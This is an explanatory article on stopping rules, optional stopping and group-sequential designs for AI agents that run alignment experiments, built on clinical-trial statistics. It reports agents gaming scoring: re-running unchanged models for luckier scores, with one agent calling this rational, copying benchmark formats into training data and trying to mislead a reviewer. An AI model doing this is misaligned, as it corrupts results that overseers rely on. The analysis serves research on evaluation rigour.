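# Stopping rules and interim decisions for AI agents running alignment experiments

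## How automated agents run alignment experiments, and where they decide

A stopping rule determines when an experiment, or a whole run of experiments, ends. An interim decision is a choice someone makes before all the planned results are in, such as to collect more data, drop a treatment, or adopt it. Clinical trials have used formal rules for such choices for decades, because a researcher who watches the results arrive and stops at a favourable moment can easily recommend a drug that does nothing. AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems behave as their developers and users intend, now has the same problem because AI agents have started to run its experiments.

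An agent here is a language model with tools. It works for hours or days at a stretch, searching the literature, writing and running code, training other models and reading their scores. Cotton-Barratt argues in *Three types of automated alignment work* (2026) that designing and running experiments is the part of alignment research that most obviously suits current AI systems. The paper treats theoretical work on what alignment should aim at as a separate kind of work to automate.

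The agent works in a loop. It proposes a *candidate*, meaning a new method or model version, and trains a model with it. A program scores the trained model on a benchmark, a fixed set of test items with a procedure for marking the answers. The agent then uses the score to choose what to do next. The best version so far is the *incumbent*, and replacing it with a candidate is a *promotion*. A *gate* is a rule for deciding from measured results whether to continue, stop or adopt a candidate. One run can repeat this loop hundreds of times, and each repetition involves a decision based on noisy scores.

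### Two systems from Anthropic

In April 2026 Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, described nine agents that worked in parallel on a problem called weak-to-strong supervision. Each agent was a copy of Claude Opus 4.6, a model from the AI company Anthropic. The problem is how to train a strong model when only a weaker model can supply the labels. The weak model stands in for human supervisors, and the strong one for a future AI system that outstrips them. Success comes down to one number, the performance gap recovered (PGR):

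$$\text{PGR} = \frac{s - w}{c - w}$$

Here $w$ is the weak teacher's score, $c$ is the strong model's score after training on correct labels, and $s$ is its score with the method under test. A PGR of 0 means the strong model scores no better than its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means it scores as well as it does when trained on correct labels.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods on a dataset of chat preferences, where the task is to pick the better of two answers, and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents then worked for five days, a total of 800 hours, and reached 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000. Anthropic reported in *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) that on data the agents had not used in their search, the best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, while the second-best reached 0.75 on mathematics and made performance worse on coding.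 When Wen and colleagues tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the gain was half a point, which is within the noise. That trial tested only one idea and scored it in a simple way, so it is weak evidence against the agents' methods in general, but it does show that a method can produce a very large gain in the agents' experiments and no detectable gain in production training.

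The second system took on a wider set of problems. In August 2026 Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, set agents to work on ten alignment failures, among them deception, sycophancy (caving in to what a user believes) and compliance with jailbreaks. Five agents, now running on Claude Opus 4.8, worked on each failure. Every method was a program that trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one GPU. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and on each of them a method earned the share of the gap that it closed between the untrained model's score and a perfect one:

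$$\text{closed} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{1 - \text{baseline}}$$

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares. This mean is zero if any benchmark fails to improve, so a method could not score well by improving only one.

The agents produced 1,601 methods across the ten failures. According to Anthropic, the best ones closed between 26% of the gap, on sycophancy, and 96%, on reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success instead of doing what the user wants). On a benchmark the agents never saw, the top method beat the untrained model for all ten failures, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers also proposed methods for seven of the failures, with up to eight hours per idea, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. The human researchers could not revise their ideas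 after seeing a score, so Chen and colleagues decline to call this a direct comparison. They also had a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, design training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. In 60 hours it tried more than 50 solutions and closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released model.

### Four interim decisions

The first choice in the loop is *when to stop measuring a candidate*. In the April system, the agent decided. It could send predictions to a remote scoring service and get back a PGR as often as it liked, with as many retrained versions of the model as it wanted. The August design removed this choice. A separate evaluator program loaded the trained model, ran a fixed set of benchmarks and returned the scores. An agent with a close result could not request more items. It could only submit again, and the rules forbade resubmitting an unchanged model to get a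 higher score by chance, though some agents did so anyway.

*Dropping a candidate* was mostly up to the agents in both systems. Statisticians call it a futility stop when an experiment ends because success has become unlikely. Wen and colleagues found that agents did better without a prescribed workflow, because they then ran quick, small tests of an idea and committed to full training only if its premise held. They also argue that an agent can drop ideas more wisely than an evolutionary search, which keeps or discards each idea on its score alone. If training fails for a technical reason, the agent can find the fault in the logs, fix it and run the idea again. This helps, but it also means that some ideas get a second or third chance while others are dropped after one small pilot, depending on how the agent reads the logs.

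The agents in the August paper started every iteration in a fresh session, with a memory file of what they had tried and how it had scored. An automatic check disqualified any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities, but otherwise the agents chose which approaches to abandon. In runs that began from a human researcher's idea, written instructions allowed the agents to switch if another mechanism clearly won after the idea had had a "fair, well-diagnosed try". Chen, Wen and Kirchner reproduce these instructions in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, an earlier version of the August paper. The instructions set no numerical threshold for "fair" or "clearly".

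In August, *promotion* happened through a leaderboard that ranked all methods by score, however small the gaps between them. Each agent read it before proposing the next method and could extend the code of any entry. For the final tests on larger models and in simulated conversations, the researchers chose the leading method with the highest held-out score. In April, the agents had a shared forum and a store of code, and each agent judged for itself which findings to build on. People later removed the entries that had gamed the scoring and picked two ideas to try on mathematics and coding. Other developers leave more of these decisions to people. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), people at the company still choose which findings deserve follow-up and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

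The last decision point is *the end of the run*. Wen and colleagues report how long their run lasted but give no rule for ending it. Eight hundred hours across nine agents averages about 89 hours each, well short of the 120 hours in five days, so evidently not all the agents worked to the end. The August agents ran until they had used 48 hours or their performance plateaued.

A plateau in scores is harder to recognise than the end of a time limit. Chen and colleagues also ran two longer searches, in which twelve agents worked for seven days on ten failures at once. On a model with 72 billion parameters, the agents submitted the winning method with 80 hours left, and none of the 112 later submissions beat it. On a 32-billion-parameter model, the best score was 17.1 after one day and 18.3 after three, which looks much like a plateau, but it reached 21.6 on the last day. A rule that stopped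 the first search early enough to avoid those 80 unproductive hours might well have stopped the second before its winning method appeared. Chen and colleagues list "when to stop an experiment early" among the agents' decisions that need more research.

### Noise, p-values and power on 200 test items

All four decisions depend on scores, which vary by chance. The August benchmarks averaged about 200 test items each, so 200 is a realistic size for an example. Suppose the incumbent answers 120 of 200 items correctly (60%) and a candidate answers 132 (66%).

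The 200 items are a sample of the questions that the benchmark's designers could have asked. Another 200 of the same kind would have produced somewhat different scores, and this variation is *sampling noise*. Its typical size is the *standard error*. For a model that gets a share $p$ of $n$ items right, it is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{200}} \approx 0.035$$

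or 3.5 percentage points for the incumbent. The candidate's score has nearly the same error. The difference between the two scores carries the noise of both, and its standard error is about 4.8 points. (That figure treats the two scores as independent. If both models answer the same items and tend to fail on the same ones, a comparison item by item is more precise. Should they disagree on only 48 of the 200, for instance, the standard error drops to about 3.4 points.)

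The candidate leads by 6 points, give or take 4.8. To judge such a lead, statisticians start from the *null hypothesis*, here the assumption that the candidate is no better than the incumbent. The *p-value* is the probability of a lead at least this large if the two models are equally good. Here it is about 0.11, so about one in nine comparisons between equally good models would give the candidate a lead of 6 points or more. People often misread the p-value as the probability that the candidate is no better than the incumbent.

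A gate might promote the candidate only if the p-value is below 0.05. With 200 items, this requires a lead of about 8 points, so the 6-point lead fails. The limit, written α, is the permitted probability of a *type I error*, which means declaring an effect that does not exist. At this gate, a type I error is a *false promotion*, in which the agent adopts a candidate that is not better than the incumbent. If the gate required no margin and promoted whichever model scored higher on a fresh test, a candidate exactly as good as the incumbent would replace it nearly half the time.

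A strict gate will reject many real improvements. If the candidate really is 6 points better, its measured lead will reach 8 points in only about one test out of three. The probability of detecting a real effect of a given size is the *power* of the test. Raising it from one third to the usual 80% would take about 800 items per model instead of 200. An agent that drops every candidate whose lead is below 8 points after 200 items will therefore discard most real 6-point improvements.

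The August agents saw their results as "gap closed", a scale that makes the noise look larger still. One of the hallucination benchmarks had a baseline of 0.577, which leaves 0.423 to gain, so at 200 items a standard error of 3.5 points in the raw score becomes about 8 points of "gap closed". Combining several benchmarks reduces some of this noise. But the standard error measures only the variation that comes from which items are in the test. It leaves out the variation from training, since the same method trained again from a different random starting point gives a slightly different model. It also leaves out any variation in marking, which can occur when an AI model marks the answers.

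The 5% guarantee holds only for a single comparison, with a sample size fixed beforehand, on data that weren't used to develop the candidate. An agent that scores 150 methods on the same benchmarks makes 150 comparisons, and because it reads each result before designing the next method, the benchmark data influence the later candidates.

### Why a false promotion matters more in alignment

Researchers in most fields can tolerate a fair number of false findings, because later experiments or real-world use expose them. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that alignment lacks this safeguard. Nobody can safely test whether an advanced AI system would do serious harm by giving it the chance, so researchers have to rely on proxies such as honesty tests and simulated scenarios. If they interpret the results too optimistically, a developer may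 release a misaligned system before anyone notices the mistake.

Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute are mainly worried about tasks with no clear standard of success, where human judgement itself goes wrong. In the August experiments, benchmarks chosen in advance determine whether a fix works, rather than open-ended human judgement, and Chen and colleagues describe the experiments as comparatively safe to automate for this reason. Their reasoning is fair, but it relies entirely on the scores and the rule for interpreting them.

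For the deception failure, Chen and colleagues took methods from different parts of the leaderboard and tested them with Petri, a tool in which one AI model holds adversarial conversations with another and a judge model rates the behaviour from 1 to 10, with higher scores being worse. One method near the bottom of the ranking had improved on the benchmarks and passed the capability check, but it scored 8.1 in the Petri conversations, against 7.5 for the model with no training. They call this a significant regression and conclude that a barely positive benchmark score is not in itself evidence of a safety gain. An agent that promoted any method with a positive score would have recorded this one as an improvement in honesty, even though it made the model more deceptive.

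A promotion also directs the work that follows. In the August runs on jailbreaks and on concealed uncertainty, the agents switched from one family of training methods to another around the midpoint, once the new family scored better. Chen and colleagues also seeded some jailbreak teams with five different human ideas, one per agent, to keep the search broad. The extra variety disappeared within about 20 methods, and nearly all proposals in the second half of the run came from one family. The researchers attribute much of this convergence to the published literature, which the agents read first, so lucky early scores should not be blamed for it. Still, when a search narrows this fast, the approach leading at that point will receive most of the remaining experiments. Bowkis and colleagues expect the damage to spread further once agents also write the metrics, since a flaw in a metric carries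 into all later research that optimises against it.

The opposite error, dropping a method that works, loses a real improvement, and usually nobody finds out. But it is easier to reverse than a false promotion, because another agent may propose the same idea later. Nothing inside the loop rechecks a falsely promoted method. Later candidates have to beat it and they extend its code, at least until someone tests the result on data that the search has never used.

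## How repeated looks at the same data produce false findings

A gate's 5% limit holds only for a single test on an amount of data fixed beforehand. Suppose the agent can add test items at any time. It scores both models on 200 items and finds the candidate's lead too small to be significant. So it adds 200 more, tests on all 400, and repeats this until the lead is significant or the budget runs out. Each inspection of the results before the planned end is an *interim look*. Statisticians call it *optional stopping* when someone decides whether to collect more data after seeing the data so far.

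### Five tests at 5%

Each look gives a candidate another chance to show a significant lead by luck, and it needs only one to be promoted. This happens even though the agent throws no results away and uses all the data it has in every test. Suppose 1,000 candidates are exactly as good as the incumbent. About 50 of them show a significant lead at the first look, and the agent promotes them. About 30 of the remaining 950 do so at the second look. By the fifth look, the agent has wrongly promoted about 130 of the 1,000.

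Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated false positive rates under repeated testing in 1969. Until then, nobody could give the probability of at least one significant result in the first 50 tests, or say whether the error rate rose noticeably only after a very large number of tests. Their calculations covered three kinds of data, including the right-or-wrong outcomes that many benchmarks produce. The error rate for ten equally spaced looks is about 19%, and the textbook chapter *Sequential Analysis* gives their results for 5, 100 and 1,000 looks.

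| Looks, each testing at 5% | Chance of at least one false positive | The same chance if every look used only new data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 14% | 23% |
| 10 | 19% | 40% |
| 100 | 37% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 53% | almost 100% |

These figures include significant differences in either direction. The agent's gate tests only whether the candidate is ahead and applies the full 5% to that direction, so its false positive rate is about 13% with five looks and 17% with ten.

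The last column shows the error rates people often expect, which assume that the looks are independent. With five independent looks at a 5% risk each, the chance of avoiding a false positive would be $0.95^5$, or 77%. The actual error rate is lower because interim looks overlap. At the fifth look, the agent has already tested four fifths of the data at the fourth, so the result can't move very far between the two. Even so, the error rate nearly triples within five looks.

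A stricter significance threshold at each look can offset the rise in false positives. McPherson showed in 1974 that ten looks require a threshold of 1.07% at each look to keep the overall false-positive rate at 5%, as the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* recounts. McPherson also wanted the trial protocol to fix the number and timing of the looks in advance. The threshold depends on the number of looks, so an eleventh look at 1.07% raises the overall rate above 5%.

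### Why unlimited looks always succeed in the end

When two models are equally good, the measured lead shrinks towards zero as the items accumulate. The standard error shrinks too, and the test depends on the ratio of the lead to its standard error, usually written $z$. This ratio keeps drifting up and down for as long as data are collected, so an agent with no limit on how long it can wait can keep collecting data until $z$ is high.

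An agent that keeps adding data and testing at the 5% level will eventually get a significant result, even if there is no real effect. Suppose it looks after 200 items, then after 20,000, then after 2 million, with a hundred times as many each time. At each look after the first, 99% of the data are new, so the result depends very little on the earlier ones, and the agent has a nearly fresh 5% chance of a false finding. The probability that $k$ such looks produce no false finding is roughly $0.95^k$, which falls towards zero as $k$ grows.

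The law of the iterated logarithm, a classical theorem of probability, describes how far $z$ strays when there is no effect:

$$\limsup_{n \to \infty} \frac{|z_n|}{\sqrt{2 \ln \ln n}} = 1$$

The term under the root grows without limit, so $z$ will eventually pass 1.96 (the two-sided 5% threshold), or 3, or any fixed number. Web developers face this problem in A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product on live users and often have no planned end. *Continuous Monitoring via Repeated Significance* (2024) shows that no constant threshold can work indefinitely for such tests, although a method's threshold can come arbitrarily close to constant.

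The growth is slow: after a million observations, $\sqrt{2 \ln \ln n}$ is still only about 2.3. For an agent with a budget of 48 hours, the eventual certainty of a false finding is mostly a theoretical worry, and the first few looks do more harm. Going from one look to five adds 9 percentage points to the error rate, while it takes 900 more looks, from 100 to 1,000, to add 16.

### The leukaemia result that disappeared

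In the 1990s, the UK Medical Research Council's AML12 trial compared four courses of treatment with five in patients with acute myeloid leukaemia. An independent committee reviewed the accumulating data twice in 1998. *Be sceptical about unexpected large apparent treatment effects* (Wheatley and Clayton, 2003) reports the hazard ratios the committee saw. Here, the hazard ratio is the death rate with five courses divided by the rate with four, so a ratio of 0.5 means that patients given five courses were dying at half the rate.

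| | Hazard ratio | 95% confidence interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| First review, 1998 | 0.47 | 0.29 to 0.77 | 0.003 |
| Second review, 1998 | 0.55 | 0.38 to 0.80 | 0.002 |
| Later analysis, 1,078 patients | 1.09 | 0.87 to 1.37 | 0.4 |

A rule of stopping at p < 0.05 would have ended the comparison at the first review, and so would McPherson's threshold of 1.07%, which already allows for ten looks. Five courses might then have become the standard treatment. The committee let the comparison continue, mainly because reductions of 53% and 45% in the odds of death seemed too large for one more course of treatment to have produced.

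The widths of the intervals imply about 65 deaths at the first review, 110 at the second and 300 in the later analysis. Given these counts, patients on the fifth course must have died at about 1.6 times the rate of the others after the second review. If the later data had shown no difference, the overall ratio would have ended near 0.8, so the later data reversed the early benefit rather than just diluting it. Wheatley and Clayton report that investigators looked for a clinical reason, such as different types of patients early and late in the trial, and found none. They conclude that chance is the most likely explanation. The case was written up because the swing was unusual, so we can't use AML12 to estimate how often this happens.

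Wheatley and Clayton conclude that committees shouldn't follow fixed rules based on a p-value and should also ask whether an effect as large as the one observed is medically plausible. That advice works where there is a long record of similar treatments to compare with. An agent testing a new way of training a model has much less evidence for comparison. In the August experiments, the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure, so hardly any result would have seemed implausibly large.

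Investigators did stop another trial early, SWOG 9701, which gave patients with advanced ovarian cancer, in remission after their first treatment, either three or twelve months of the drug paclitaxel. According to the trade publication Applied Clinical Trials, the trial ended after an interim analysis showed that the longer treatment delayed progression of the disease by an extra seven months. The final analysis showed no survival benefit, and a quarter of the patients on the longer treatment had grade 2 or 3 nerve damage. The seven-month delay may have been real, but progression was a stand-in for survival. Stopping a trial when a stand-in looks good leaves less data for checking the outcome that patients care about, and an alignment experiment that stops on a benchmark score runs the same risk.

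### Trials stopped early for benefit

Stopping early also exaggerates the size of a real effect, because a smaller sample needs a larger lead to pass the gate. With 200 test items per model, the 5% gate requires a lead of about 8 points. With 50 items, the standard error is twice as large, so the gate requires about 16. An agent that promotes a candidate after 50 items has therefore recorded a lead at least that large. If the candidate is really 3 points better, the promotion is correct, but the reported gain is more than five times the true gain.

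Montori and colleagues (2005), in *Randomized trials stopped early for benefit*, reviewed 143 medical trials that had ended early because the treatment seemed to work. The odds of reporting a large effect were 28 times as high in trials with few events (deaths, heart attacks or other outcomes being counted) as in trials with more. In 94% of the trials, the published article left out at least one of four items: the planned sample size, the interim analysis at which the trial stopped, whether a stopping rule had guided the decision, and an analysis adjusted for the early stop. The adjusted analysis was missing for 129 of the 143 trials.

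The odds ratio of 28 is weak evidence on its own, because a small trial can cross a significance threshold only with a large effect, as in the example with 50 items. Small stopped trials would therefore report large effects whether or not the treatments worked. Measuring how far the results were from the truth required comparing them with other trials of the same treatments.

*Stopping Randomized Trials Early for Benefit and Estimation of Treatment Effects* (Bassler, Briel and colleagues, 2010) compared 91 trials that were stopped early with 424 trials that addressed the same 63 questions and were not stopped early. Reviewers who couldn't see the results judged whether the trials were similar enough to compare. For each question, the team calculated the relative risk, which is the risk of the bad outcome with the treatment divided by the risk without it. They then divided the relative risk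 from the stopped trials by the relative risk from the others. If stopping early made no difference, this ratio would be 1. It was 0.71 (confidence interval 0.65 to 0.77), which means that where the other trials found a 20% reduction in risk, a stopped trial would on average report a 43% reduction.

The number of events mattered a great deal:

| Events in the stopped trial | Ratio of relative risks |
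|---|---|
| Fewer than 200 | 0.37 |
| 200 to 500 | 0.65 |
| More than 500 | 0.88 |

Three quarters of the stopped trials had a preplanned stopping rule. After Bassler and colleagues accounted for the number of events, having a rule made no detectable difference to the exaggeration. They concluded that a formal rule isn't enough to prevent it, and that investigators should wait for a large number of events before considering stopping.

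### The statisticians' reply

The paper drew four letters of protest, and several signatories had spent their careers designing interim analyses. Scott Berry, Bradley Carlin and Jason Connor called the comparison circular. A trial stops early because its results are good, so sorting trials by whether they stopped early means sorting them partly by their results. They likened it to a trial that assigns patients to the treatment group after seeing which patients recovered. Steven Goodman, Donald Berry and Janet Wittes added that bias is a property of a procedure and has no meaning for a subset of its results. The bias is negligible when averaged over every trial that follows a given plan, including those that run to the end.

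Both sides have the arithmetic right, as a small example shows. An agent compares a candidate with an equally good incumbent on 200 items. If the candidate leads by more than 8 points, the agent stops and records that lead. Otherwise it adds 200 items and records the lead over all 400. It stops early in 5% of cases, and the average recorded lead in those cases is 10 points, all of it noise. In the other 95%, the average lead is about a quarter of a point below zero, because the runs with the luckiest first 200 items have already stopped. The average error over all cases is a quarter of a point. Goodman and colleagues are describing this overall error, while Bassler and colleagues are describing something closer to the 10-point error in the runs that stop early.

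Some of those 10 points would appear even without early stopping, because selecting significant results favors lucky ones even in a test with no interim looks. Freidlin and Korn (2009), in *Stopping clinical trials early for benefit*, therefore argue that the fair comparison is between trials that stopped early and fixed-size trials that were also positive. The next table makes that comparison for the example, with both tests at the 5% threshold.

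| True lead | Average recorded lead, stopped at 200 items | Average recorded lead, significant after a fixed 400 items |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 10.1 | 7.1 |
| 5 points | 11.0 | 8.2 |
| 10 points | 12.8 | 10.7 |

Stopping early adds 2 to 3 points here, but much of the exaggeration occurs even without it. When the true lead is large, both figures are closer to the truth. Freidlin and Korn simulated trials with two commonly used sets of strict stopping thresholds, which require much stronger evidence early on than the 5% gate does. They found that stopping after at least half of the planned information has a negligible effect on the estimate, while stopping very early can inflate it considerably. They limit this result to adequately powered trials with a well-designed plan made in advance.

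So the 0.71 overstates the effect of stopping. Bassler and colleagues also compared the stopped trials with all trials on the same question, including the stopped ones, and got a ratio of 0.85. That ratio understates the effect, because the stopped trials are partly being compared with themselves. In their reply to the letters, Guyatt, Bassler and Montori accept that the best figure could be either of these or something in between. The share of questions for which the pooled trials failed to show a significant benefit depends even more on whether the stopped trials are included. Without them it is 62%, which makes it sound as if most of the stopped trials had backed useless treatments. With them it is 25%.

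The matching had flaws too. Edward Korn, Boris Freidlin and Margaret Mooney of the US National Cancer Institute pointed out that the review compared early-stopped trials of trastuzumab after breast cancer surgery with three other trials, two of which had enrolled patients whose cancer had already spread. They also cited a trial that stopped with just 90 patients, in which 30% of those who received radiotherapy as well as chemotherapy were alive after three years, compared with none of the others. Its result was in line with those of trials that had not stopped early. Their examples are a fair warning against assuming that small stopped trials are wrong, but three examples don't show that cancer research is exempt from the problem. Guyatt and colleagues replied that the ratio for all the cancer and blood disease trials in the review was 0.75, close to the overall figure.

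The critics differed on the stopped trials. Goodman and colleagues wrote that estimates from trials stopped early are correct on average. In the example above, that holds only if one also counts the experiments that continued. Susan Ellenberg, David DeMets and Thomas Fleming accepted that a trial stopped early for benefit tends to overestimate the effect, and noted that researchers don't apply the available statistical corrections as often as they should. The two camps disagree less about when the problem is serious than the tone of the letters suggests. The ratio of 0.37 for trials with fewer than 200 events and Freidlin and Korn's warning about very early looks both concern trials stopped with little data. Bassler, Montori and colleagues (2013) maintained in *Reflections on meta-analyses involving trials stopped early for benefit* that the overestimate can be large, particularly when events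 are few.

The defence of early stopping applies poorly to agents. The average bias is negligible only if someone also uses the experiments that ran on and came out slightly low, since these balance the lucky ones. But agents build on the high scores at the top of a leaderboard. The ethical argument is weaker too. Ellenberg and colleagues object to assigning patients to an inferior treatment to get a more precise estimate, which is a powerful reason to stop in medicine. Another test does no harm to a benchmark item, so an agent that stops measuring a promising candidate early saves only some computing time.

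### When a peek costs nothing

Clinical trials have committees, protocols and a limited number of interim analyses, but in most laboratory research it is easy to peek at the data early, and nobody records it. Psychologists have long known the consequences. *SNOOP* (2006) presented a program to demonstrate them because personal computers had made it easy and tempting to check the data before reaching the target sample size. Peeking raises the rate of false positives when the effect doesn't exist, and inflates estimates of the effect's size and the study's power when it does.

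A researcher might test 20 people in each of two groups and, if the result isn't significant, add 10 people to each group, test again and stop there whatever the result. Even this single extra look raises the false positive rate from 5% to nearly 8%. The rate is higher still for a researcher who would have gone on adding people, even if the second test was significant, because it depends on what the researcher would have done had the data come out differently. Readers of the finished article can't see what the researcher would have done, though when the researcher is an agent they sometimes can, if someone has kept the transcript of its reasoning.

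### Re-running an unchanged model

The agents in the August system couldn't ask for more test items, so some of them submitted the same model again as a substitute for optional stopping.

After each run, Chen and colleagues had AI monitors read the full record of every method, including the agents' written reasoning, and rate how suspicious it was. The monitors' instructions listed "reporting the best of many seeds or evaluation runs" as cheating. Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating attempts in 39 of the 1,601 methods, and in 26 of those the agent re-ran a model in the hope of a better score. One agent reasoned that it was "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model" and that replication was therefore "the rational move". Others of the 39 copied the benchmarks' format into their training data or tried to mislead the reviewer that approved proposals, and none of those reached the top three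 of a leaderboard. One re-run reached the top three, but it was a lucky repeat of a method that already worked well, and Chen and colleagues did not select it as the method they reported.

The agent understood its situation correctly. If a leaderboard ranks entries by score and counts each repeat as another entry, re-running a method can raise its rank but not lower it, and the only downside is the time it takes.

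How much it can gain depends on what varies between runs. The test items stay the same, so a re-run doesn't change the random error from choosing them, which produced most of the noise in the earlier examples. The remaining variation comes from the marking and, if the model generates its answers with some randomness, from the answers themselves. Some of the August benchmarks compare the probabilities that a model assigns to fixed answers, so re-running them should give almost the same number. Others have a language model grade free text or a whole conversation, so their results can vary more.

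Suppose that repeated scores of one unchanged model scatter around its long-run average with a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 2 percentage points. The expected value of the best of $k$ independent runs is

$$\mathbb{E}[\max] = \mu + m_k\,\sigma$$

where $\mu$ is the long-run average and $m_k$ is the expected maximum of $k$ draws from a standard normal distribution. The last column of the table gives the chance that at least one run comes out 3.3 points or more too high, which happens to a single run one time in twenty.

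| Runs | $m_k$ | Expected excess of the best run | Chance of a run at least 3.3 points too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 points | 5% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.1 | 10% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.3 | 23% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.1 | 40% |
| 20 | 1.87 | 3.7 | 64% |

These chances match the "only new data" column in the first table. Ten looks at accumulating data raise a 5% error rate to 19%, while keeping the best of ten separate runs raises it to 40%. Interim looks raise it less because each look includes all the earlier data, so bad luck in the early batches still holds the total down. Keeping only the best run discards that bad luck.

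The excess is larger on the scale the agents saw. On the hallucination benchmark, which had a baseline of 0.577, 2.3 points of luck would appear as an extra 5.5% of the gap closed. That is enough to reorder methods with similar scores but not to make a bad method win, which is consistent with the one re-run that reached a top three.

Repeating a measurement is good practice if the agent keeps all the results. The average of five runs has no upward bias, and its standard deviation is 0.9 points, compared with 2 for a single run. Chen and colleagues trained each human researcher's idea from three random seeds. A leaderboard that showed the average of all runs of a model would remove the incentive to rerun it in the hope of a lucky score, since another run would be as likely to lower the average as to raise it. It would also make the ranking more accurate.

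The count of 26 probably understates how often luck of this kind entered the results. An agent could also alter a setting that makes no real difference, train again and submit the result as a new method. It would get a fresh draw of the marking noise, and of the training noise as well. Nobody would flag it, and the agent might sincerely believe that the change had helped. There was plenty of opportunity, because the methods resembled one another so closely: on sycophancy, 98% of them trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. The April system, with its unlimited scoring, was more permissive still. (Choosing the best of many methods that really do differ inflates the winner's score too, but there the search may also have found something.)

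Repeated attempts can also get a model through a pass-or-fail check that it should fail. If such a model has a 20% chance of passing on any one attempt, it will pass at least once in five attempts with probability $1 - 0.8^5$, or 67%. In the week-long search on the 72-billion-parameter model, a submission failed if it refused harmless requests significantly more often than the untrained model. To decide this, Chen and colleagues compared the lower end of a confidence interval with a limit of 1.005. The winning model's interval began at 1.004, and they acknowledge that a verdict this close is subject to real measurement noise. Another submission had a higher safety score, 42.8 against the winner's 38.7, but failed only this check, with an interval that began at 1.011. A second audit of the same two models could have reversed both verdicts.

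## Interim looks planned in advance

An agent can check its results five times without raising its error rate if it fixes the number of looks and a stricter threshold for each before collecting any data. Statisticians call this a *group-sequential design* because the data arrive in groups, with a test after each. McPherson's design uses the same threshold, 1.07%, at each of ten looks. The threshold can also vary between looks, and how it varies affects how often an experiment stops early and how much evidence it has by then.

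Suppose an agent has fine-tuned a model (trained it further) to make it safer, and wants to compare this candidate with the incumbent. An auditing program tries to coax harmful answers out of both. The incumbent gives a harmful answer in 20% of conversations, and the agent hopes the candidate does so in only 15%. The plan allows for up to five batches, each with 200 conversations per model, so a full audit takes 1,000 conversations per model. A single test at the end, at the usual 5% significance level, would detect a real drop from 20% to 15% about 90% of the time.

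### Five thresholds from one equation

Let $x_i$ be the candidate's lead in batch $i$ divided by the standard error of that lead. If the two models are equally safe, each $x_i$ follows a standard normal distribution, to a good approximation, and the batches are independent because each consists of new conversations. The test statistic after $k$ batches uses all the data so far:

$$Z_k = \frac{x_1 + x_2 + \dots + x_k}{\sqrt{k}}$$

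Each $Z_k$ on its own is also standard normal, so a threshold of 1.645 gives a 5% error rate at any single look. Together they are correlated, because later statistics contain the earlier batches. The correlation between looks $j$ and $k$, with $j$ the earlier, is $\sqrt{j/k}$. That is 0.45 for the first and last looks and 0.89 for the last two. To hold the error rate of the whole audit at 5%, the thresholds $c_1$ to $c_5$ must satisfy

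$$P(Z_1 < c_1,\; Z_2 < c_2,\; \dots,\; Z_5 < c_5) = 0.95$$

when the models are equally safe. A computer can work out this probability batch by batch. It takes the distribution of the running total among audits that have not yet stopped, adds the noise of another batch, and removes the share that crosses the next threshold.

One equation can't determine five thresholds, so someone has to choose how they vary from look to look. In 1977 Stuart Pocock proposed using the same threshold every time, which for five looks is 2.12, or a p-value of 1.7%. Two years later Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed thresholds that start very high and fall: $c_k = 1.75\sqrt{5/k}$. Under their rule, the running total $x_1 + \dots + x_k$ has to reach about 3.9 for a candidate to win, whether after one batch or five.

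| Conversations per model | O'Brien–Fleming threshold | Lead it requires | Pocock threshold | Lead it requires | Lead in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 3.92 | 14.8 points | 2.12 | 8.0 points | 4.0 points |
| 400 | 2.77 | 7.4 | 2.12 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| 600 | 2.26 | 5.0 | 2.12 | 4.6 | 5.5 |
| 800 | 1.96 | 3.7 | 2.12 | 4.0 | |
| 1,000 | 1.75 | 3.0 | 2.12 | 3.6 | |

In the example, the candidate gives 33 harmful answers in the first batch and the incumbent gives 41. Under both rules, the agent continues. After two batches the counts are 58 and 82 out of 400, a lead of 6 points, with $Z_2 = 2.24$. An agent that tested at 5% every time would promote the candidate now, and so would one using Pocock's rule. Under O'Brien–Fleming, the agent has to run a third batch, which brings the counts to 90 and 123 out of 600. The lead falls to 5.5 points, but $Z_3$ is 2.50, above the threshold of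 2.26. The agent promotes the candidate and cancels the last two batches, saving 800 conversations across the two models.

How much a plan saves on average depends on whether the candidate is any good.

| Plan | Average batches if there is no difference | Average batches if the candidate is 5 points safer | Chance of promoting the safer candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test after five batches | 5 | 5 | 90% |
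| O'Brien–Fleming | 4.95 | 3.5 | 89% |
| Pocock | 4.9 | 3.0 | 84% |
| O'Brien–Fleming, also stopping from the second batch on if the candidate has no lead | 3.2 | 3.4 | 88% |

Pocock's rule saves 40% of the audits when the candidate works, but it misses more good candidates. It also has a 21% chance of promoting this candidate after a single batch, in which case the recorded lead would be at least 8 points when the true lead is 5. O'Brien–Fleming has a 0.5% chance of stopping that early. It seems the better default for an agent that will build on the recorded gain, because it makes very early stops rare, and those stops inflated estimates most in Freidlin and Korn's simulations.

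### When the looks do not fall on schedule

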